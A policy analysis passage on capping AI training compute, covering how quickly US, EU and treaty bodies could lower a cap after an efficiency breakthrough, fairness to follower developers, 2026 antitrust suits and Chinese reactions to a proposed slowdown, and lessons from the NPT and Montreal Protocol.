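In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended courts' 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. If Congress capped "training compute" without defining it, a developer could argue that post-training doesn't count, and a court would no longer have to accept the agency's reasonable interpretation.

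*Loper Bright* still allows Congress to give an agency discretion explicitly. A law could authorise the agency to lower the number and decide which operations count. Judges would then check whether the agency had stayed within that authority and explained its reasons. The ruling is therefore a much greater obstacle to a cap that an agency bases on an old law than to one that Congress writes carefully.

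American courts might also refuse to enforce a cap changed by a treaty body. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that a decision by the Montreal Protocol's members to exempt some uses of a pesticide was an international commitment, not law that American courts could enforce. It reached this conclusion partly because the alternative would raise constitutional questions about delegation. Congress had already instructed the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own phase-out rules whenever the protocol's deadlines moved earlier. A law implementing a compute treaty could contain a similar instruction, so that an American agency would apply each new cap.

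Elected politicians also have different powers to overrule a regulator in the EU and the US. In the EU, Parliament or the member states' governments can block a delegated act by objecting within three months. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power to adopt such acts at any time, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* shows. The US Congress can't give one of its chambers a similar veto, because the Supreme Court ruled that unconstitutional in 1983. Both chambers must pass a resolution to cancel an agency's new cap, and the president can veto the resolution.

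### A tenfold improvement overnight

Suppose training runs are capped at 10^26 FLOP, and a dangerous system would take 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods. Someone then discovers a method that cuts the compute needed for any capability tenfold. A legal run can now produce the dangerous system, and the cap would have to fall to 10^25 FLOP to restore the old margin.

The leader, with a million H100s, can complete a run at the existing cap in about three days. M, with 100,000, needs 29 days, and a developer with 10,000 needs 290. The table assumes that the regulator and all three developers learn of the method on the first day.

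| Arrangement | When the lower cap could take effect | Who could have finished a run by then |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's Director-General | The same day, for 30 days | Nobody |
| Emergency rule by an American agency | Days or weeks | Probably the leader |
| EU delegated act | Four to seven months, plus drafting | The leader and M |
| Montreal procedure | One to two years | All three |
| SB 53's annual review | Up to about two years | All three |
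| Preset formula | When legislators change it (22 months for the latest emissions reform) | All three |

A formula that cuts the cap threefold every year would offset only ordinary progress, so the cap would stay ten times too high until someone intervened.

An American agency normally must publish a draft and consider public comments, which can take a year or more. It can skip this step if it has good cause, such as an urgent danger, but developers would probably challenge the decision in court. The EU's procedure has no such shortcut. The Commission consults national experts, usually takes public comments for four weeks, and then gives Parliament and national governments three months to object, or six if either asks for an extension. It might act sooner against individual models by designating them after an alert from its panel.

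The Montreal figures come from adding the six months' notice before a meeting to the six months' delay after it. If the discovery came just too late for one annual meeting, governments would wait for the next. In California, a discovery in January 2027, just after the first report, might not appear in a report until January 2028. An ordinary law passed that year would take effect in January 2029. Legislators could act sooner on their own initiative, and a law can take effect immediately if two-thirds of both chambers vote for it.

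Slow procedures also give developers advance warning. Once a regulator publishes a draft limit, every developer knows that runs above it will soon be illegal and has a reason to start one before it takes effect. During the EU's three-month objection period, M could complete three runs. A cap law could prevent this by freezing all runs above the proposed limit as soon as the regulator publishes it, even if the final decision comes months later.

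Any change to the cap also needs a rule for runs already in progress. If M is on day 20 of its 29-day run when the cap falls, a rule that covers only new runs lets M finish. MIRI's draft lets the technical body pause a whole class of monitored runs if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour. Those runs stay paused until the body considers them safe.

All of this depends on the regulator knowing about the discovery. A company that found the method could keep it secret and complete a legal run in three days. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by allowing monitored runs to use only techniques on an official list. A declared run couldn't use the new method until officials had approved it, so the cap wouldn't have to change immediately. Developers would wait longer to use harmless improvements, and inspectors would have to understand unfamiliar code well enough to notice what was new.

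### Making it easier to lower a cap than to raise it

The Director-General's 30-day power to cut the cap would be less useful if one country could wait for a cut to lapse. A treaty could instead let either the United States or China order a permanent cut but require both to agree before the cap rises. Delay and disagreement would then lead to a lower cap.

But a cut affects the leader more than a follower. If the cap falls from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP, the leader has to make its largest runs ten times smaller, while M, which trains at 10^26, loses nothing at first. A government whose companies were behind would have a reason to order cuts until those companies caught up. The treaty could guard against this by requiring evidence from the technical body before a cut, though the evidence would rarely be conclusive.

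One-way rules also preserve mistakes. Suppose algorithms do not improve, and each yearly review is equally likely to set the safe level twice too high or twice too low. If the cap can fall but never rise, one low estimate leaves it at half the right level. After five reviews, there is a 97% chance that this has happened. If efficiency improved threefold a year, better algorithms would make up for the mistake in about eight months, provided nobody lowered the cap again. Asymmetric rules are therefore best suited to a period of fast algorithmic progress, and a country that halted that progress would need a workable way to raise the cap.

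A treaty could require a two-thirds council vote to raise a cap, rather than unanimity. The draft with a 15-member council sets that threshold for exceptions. The treaty could also require a published safety case and a waiting period before any increase, but let a simple majority lower the cap.

### What happens when a rule expires

Legislators often give a new power an end date so that someone has to justify keeping it. The EU delegated power to the Commission for five years from 1 August 2024. According to *EU AI Act*, a copy of Article 97, the delegation then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the governments object. At least nine months before the period ends, the Commission must report on how it has used the power.

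If a cap itself expired, opponents would only have to block its renewal instead of winning a majority to repeal it. The American ban on some semi-automatic weapons ended this way in 2004, when Congress let it lapse after ten years. An expired compute cap would also release the whole overhang at once.

An expiry date can tighten a cap if the default that follows is stricter. A treaty could lower the cap threefold every year unless the council voted to keep it unchanged. This would combine a formula with an expert body, and a deadlock would no longer weaken the cap. The council would still need emergency powers to respond to a sudden discovery, and a cap that kept falling would eventually be too low to enforce. MIRI's agreement has no end date but provides for a review conference every three years, which is a long time if efficiency improves 27-fold between conferences.

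### The power of unelected officials

A Director-General who can lower a cap alone could quickly destroy much of the value of a company's plans. A developer that had borrowed billions of dollars to train at 10^26 FLOP could still use its chips to serve customers if the cap fell, but its lenders might not have agreed to fund that alone. Anyone trading the company's shares could also profit from knowing about a change in advance. If officials can decide which methods developers may use, they could favour one country's industry or keep a newcomer out.

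Supporters of delegation can point to central banks. Most democracies let unelected officials set interest rates, which affect far more people than a compute cap would. They delegate this decision because politicians facing an election may want lower rates than the economy can sustain. Politicians may likewise want to set a compute cap too high, since the benefits of a more capable model come quickly and the danger is uncertain.

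Officials who set compute caps would be harder to judge than central bankers. The public can see whether inflation has stayed near a central bank's target, but if no catastrophe occurs, nobody can tell whether the cap prevented one or was ten times lower than necessary. Officials would probably be blamed much more for a disaster than for useful models that nobody built, which would give them a reason to be too cautious. They might also hope to work later for the companies they regulate, which would give them a reason to be too lenient.

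A legislature could reduce the risk by setting a range. It might let officials move the cap between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, require them to publish their reasons, and keep any decision outside that range for itself. In the overnight case, officials could cut the cap from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP immediately. If a second tenfold discovery followed, they could not lower the cap further, and the legislature would have to decide whether to extend their authority while developers were already able to use the method.

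## Fairness to followers

A government that caps training compute also decides whether latecomers may ever build what the leaders already have. People who call a cap fair or unfair usually have one of three standards in mind:

- The same limit: one number applies to every developer.
- The same burden: the cap costs every developer about as much, in lost growth or in money.
- The same eventual position: a developer that starts behind can end up level with the leaders.

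### The standards applied to three developers

The leader, M and S again start at 10^27, 10^26 and 10^25 FLOP. Without a cap, each would train with 125 times as much compute after three years. The table shows how many times smaller each developer's run would be under each of four rules, all of which let developers keep their old models. The last column compares the followers' newest models with the leader's best one, in effective compute.

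| Rule | Leader's run after three years | M's | S's | Followers' models relative to the leader's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP for everyone | 125 times smaller | 12.5 times | 1.25 times | Equal |
| 10^26 FLOP for everyone | 1,250 times | 125 times | 12.5 times | Equal |
| 10^26 FLOP for everyone, falling threefold a year | 34,000 times | 3,400 times | 340 times | A tenth |
| Each developer stays at its present compute | 125 times | 125 times | 125 times | M a tenth, S a hundredth |

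The uniform caps are all fair in the sense that they set the same limit for everyone. Under the falling cap, however, the leader's old model stays ten times ahead of anything a follower is allowed to train for as long as the rule lasts. Under the fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP, the old model stays ahead for 2.1 years, until better algorithms make up the tenfold difference.

A freeze at present levels takes away the same proportion of everyone's growth and preserves the ranking. If everyone would otherwise grow at the same rate, a follower can draw level with the leader only if the leader gives up more growth, so no rule can both bring them level and reduce their growth by the same proportion.

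Measured in money, the burden may be heavier for M. The leader can sell its old model while it waits, but M may have borrowed to build a model that it can no longer train. Fixed costs also weigh more on small companies. If audits cost $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue and 20% for one with $100 million.

### Companies behind the leaders

The dispute became practical on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the leading companies to slow down together. Smaller companies objected within days. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, a report by the American public radio network NPR and published by WKAR, collects several of their complaints.

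David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a UAE-backed developer of open-source AI, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He expects that whoever has the strongest model when a freeze begins will dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a "privately coordinated slowdown" would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most compute, capital and distribution. Perplexity, based in San Francisco, recommended scepticism whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position.

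Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (one of the two American antitrust agencies), said that a small company that cannot compete on quality could have to sell itself to an incumbent or close.

They all objected to a freeze or a private agreement, not to a compute cap itself. A freeze would keep Bellamy's institute six months behind, whereas a cap at the leaders' level would let it catch up in about six months at the scenario's growth rates.

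### The antitrust suit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini objected too, and on 18 September they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that this would make their subscriptions worth less (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The alleged agreement consists largely of public statements. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them.

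According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs also cite the July statement by AI company employees as an early step. They would accept each company slowing down on its own. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Their argument therefore threatens a cap that companies arrange among themselves much more than one that Congress enacts. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, but Sam Altman of OpenAI saw no need to wait for one.

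The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate the claims against it from the rest of the suit and to move its dispute with customers from court to arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in late October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to separate the company from the case. That ruling did not decide whether the companies made an illegal agreement. The suit was still a proposed class action, so the four plaintiffs did not yet represent other subscribers.

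These subscribers and the smaller AI companies want different things. If the leaders slow down and Cohere does not have to, Cohere gains, while a ChatGPT subscriber gets a product that improves more slowly.

In another lawsuit, filed in November, four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a state court in San Francisco for something close to a cap on leaders alone. They want the court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, the groups rely on California's unfair competition law, and existing products would stay on sale. If the groups won, Cohere could keep training while the five leaders could not, the reverse of what Frosst fears.

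### Chinese reactions

Amodei's essay also asked the American government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, answered that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a Cold War playbook. In an editorial quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, it accused Amodei of trying to hold China back with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to shut China out of AI governance.

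Reports differ on what the Commerce Ministry was responding to when it joined in. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presents the ministry's charge of American "technological hegemony" as a response to the essay. The Korea Times reports that the ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly while rejecting American claims about distillation.

China's objections concern the chip restrictions at least as much as the slowdown. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator whom Stan quotes, complained that Amodei wants China's cooperation in pacing AI while openly trying to widen the American lead. The restrictions would also change the effect of a uniform cap. If chip controls held the growth of M's compute to 1.5-fold a year, M would take 5.7 years instead of 1.4 to reach a cap of 10^27 FLOP. For most of that time, only the leader could train up to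 the limit that the law set for everyone.

China Daily, another state newspaper, objected to the procedure, calling the proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). A cap could meet all three standards of fairness and still be open to this complaint if the followers had no say in it.

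### Losing a market and losing autonomy

Cohere's complaint is about losing a market. In principle, compensation could resolve it, because investors who receive what a forbidden model would have earned are no worse off.

The Chinese government's complaint is mainly about autonomy. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told reporters that China and the United States each want to stop the other from establishing a "tech chokepoint" over them. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that some countries could now use AI to find weaknesses in Chinese infrastructure on a large scale. A payment would not remove that danger, nor would a subscription to an American model, which the supplier could cancel in a crisis.

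Some followers have both complaints. The Institute of Foundation Models competes for customers, but a government backs it, presumably in part to avoid depending on foreign models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. That is a commercial complaint, although Chinese officials mostly talk about security. A regulator has to find out which complaint matters more to a particular follower before it can offer anything useful in return.

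### The lock-in argument

The smaller companies' objection rests on four claims:

1. When a cap begins, the leaders have the strongest models and may keep them.
2. The cap stops followers from building equally strong ones.
3. Without the cap, followers would have caught up.
4. The strongest models win customers and money that a follower cannot later win back.

If all four are true, a cap keeps today's leaders in place.

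Almost every proposal grandfathers existing models, so the claim about old models holds for nearly all of them. Whether followers can match those models depends on the cap. Under a fixed cap of 10^27 FLOP, M matches the leader's first model within a year, but under a falling cap that starts at 10^26 FLOP, it never does.

The weakest claim is that followers would have caught up without a cap. In the scenario, M stays ten times behind without one, because the leader's compute grows as fast as M's. Matching the leader would also cost far more without a cap. After three years, a run at a fixed cap of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $300 million, while the uncapped leader's run would cost about $37 billion. A fixed cap prevents the leaders from outspending everyone else on a single run, and many more companies could raise $300 million than $37 billion.

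Still, newcomers have sometimes caught up without a cap. xAI was founded in 2023 and did the largest known training run two years later. A cap set in 2023 below the training compute of the models that then existed would have prevented that run but left OpenAI's GPT-4 on the market.

Customers could stay with the leaders even after followers had equally good models. A cap on training does not take away the capital and distribution Frosst mentioned, and a share cap might make them more valuable. In Larsen and Dean's example of a 20% cap, a leader would have 2.7 times as much compute for serving customers. It could then cut its prices, which would help subscribers but make it harder for Cohere to compete.

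The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds a financial motive for agreeing to slow down. AI companies lose money because each has to keep spending on training to stay ahead of the others, and an agreement would let them all spend less without fear of being overtaken. The article compares Amodei's plan for companies to verify each other's safety practices with the American railways' lobbying for published rates to stop members of their cartel from secretly offering discounts.

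The comparison is partly fair, because a cartel and a safety agreement both need to catch members who cheat. But unlike a railway cartel, which kept prices up, a training cap leaves companies free to compete on price. The article also argues that the rules would stifle new companies, although it quotes Amodei as asking for regulation of frontier companies. A rule with a size threshold spares most start-ups until they grow. The leaders may well gain from a slowdown, but that does not show whether followers would lose.

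The lock-in argument is therefore strong against a freeze. Susan Rice, a former American national security adviser, has proposed one that would stop China and the United States from training or releasing new models until both could ensure that people would stay in control. The argument is equally strong against a lower cap for followers, and against a uniform cap that stays below the effective compute of the leaders' old models. It is weak against a fixed cap at or above the frontier, under which the leader loses the most growth.

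### The nuclear bargain

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) grandfathers countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They may keep their weapons, while all other members promise never to acquire any. China qualified by a little over two years, having tested its first bomb in October 1964. India first tested in 1974, too late to qualify. The United States and the Soviet Union, both of which could keep their weapons, had written the main draft.

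The other countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for promises that they would have access to peaceful nuclear technology and that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably helped to limit the number of nuclear-armed countries. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s, but today there are nine. Alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged countries from building weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

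The nuclear powers have only partly kept their side of the bargain. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended. None of the five recognised nuclear powers has given up its arsenal, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. In 2017, partly out of frustration with the slow progress, 122 governments voted for a separate treaty to ban nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

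Access to civilian nuclear technology did not remain a reward for joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from their usual conditions, although it had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. Followers under a compute cap would have reason to worry about similar exceptions.

### The ozone bargain

The Montreal Protocol also treats rich and poor countries differently, but only until both reach the same limit. Developing countries that used little of the restricted chemicals received an extra ten years to meet the original limits. Their final deadline for giving up the main CFCs was 2010, 14 years after the industrialised countries' deadline.

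In 1990 members also created a fund to pay developing countries' additional costs, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory to other chemicals. China and India had refused to join the protocol without such help, and both joined within two years of the decision. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in grants. Developing and industrialised countries each have seven seats on its executive committee. This equal split is a better response than the NPT's to the complaint about who writes the rules.

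Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals the protocol was created to control. But China's use of CFCs grew during the delay it was allowed. After the 2010 deadline, air samples revealed new emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical used to make insulating foam, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the findings became public.

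A compute treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol by letting followers train above a low cap for a few years. But a few more tonnes of CFCs do little extra damage, whereas a single training run might produce a catastrophic model. The CFC-11 violation went undetected for years, but the ozone layer could still recover. The Montreal bargain therefore suits a compute cap best if followers' extra models would be no more dangerous than those the leaders already have.

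### Remedies and what they cost in safety

#### Headroom for followers

A regulator could let each follower exceed the cap once to train a model as capable as the best grandfathered one. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, M could do this after ten months with about 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, instead of waiting 2.1 years for algorithms good enough to match that model within the cap.

The regulator would have to define the allowance in effective compute. If the regulator instead let M use the full 10^27 FLOP that the leader once used, after 17 months M could train a model with almost five times the effective compute of the leader's old one. The allowance also lets more developers hold dangerous models, which raises the chance that at least one of them causes a serious incident.

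#### Access to the leaders' models

Requiring the leaders to sell access on equal terms doesn't give anyone else the weights, so it reduces safety less than headroom does. More customers would be able to misuse the models, but the leaders can monitor them and cut them off.

Access does little for autonomy because the supplier can cut off its customers. A treaty could place a copy of the model in a guarded data centre in the follower's country, under joint control. That would make the follower harder to cut off, but it would also give thieves another site to attack, and the host government might seize the copy. Access also might not save Cohere's business if the leader sold the same model directly to Cohere's customers.

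#### Compensation

Compensating followers for a lost market addresses their complaint without allowing anyone to train a more capable model. The Montreal Protocol's fund could pay for documented costs at existing factories, but a company can't document the profits it would have made from a model it never built. Companies with no realistic prospect of reaching the frontier would have a reason to claim that they had been about to reach it.

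M could also spend cash on chips. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 for each H100, $1 billion would buy M another 32,000 and shorten its breakout time to 10^27 FLOP from 290 days to 220. A fund could avoid this by paying for services built on permitted models, or for defences against cyberattacks. The leaders could finance it through a levy on their earnings from grandfathered models, since the cap protects those earnings from new competition.

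#### Retiring grandfathered models

Ordering the leaders to stop using models above the cap would remove their advantage immediately and take the most capable models off the market. It is the only remedy here that could make the world safer in the short run.

However, nobody can yet verify that a company has deleted every copy, so an honest leader would lose its model while a dishonest one secretly kept its own. Hospitals and software companies would lose their best tools for finding security flaws, while attackers could keep using open-weight models they had already downloaded. The leaders would also have much less reason to support the treaty. They would find it easier to accept a gradual retirement. Under a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP, newly trained models match the leader's old one after about two years, so the leader would lose little by retiring the old one then.

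#### An expiry date

If the rule has an end date, followers know their position is temporary. But if the cap itself expires, that releases the whole overhang.

It would be safer to let only the inequality expire. Followers could have a lower cap for three years, for example, after which the treaty would apply the same cap to everyone. Raising the followers' cap to the leader's level would let more developers build the most capable permitted models, while lowering the leader's would avoid that but be harder to negotiate. The treaty should also set the shared cap in advance. The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, which gave countries without nuclear weapons some leverage over countries that had them. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely in exchange for new promises on disarmament, and after that the countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse.
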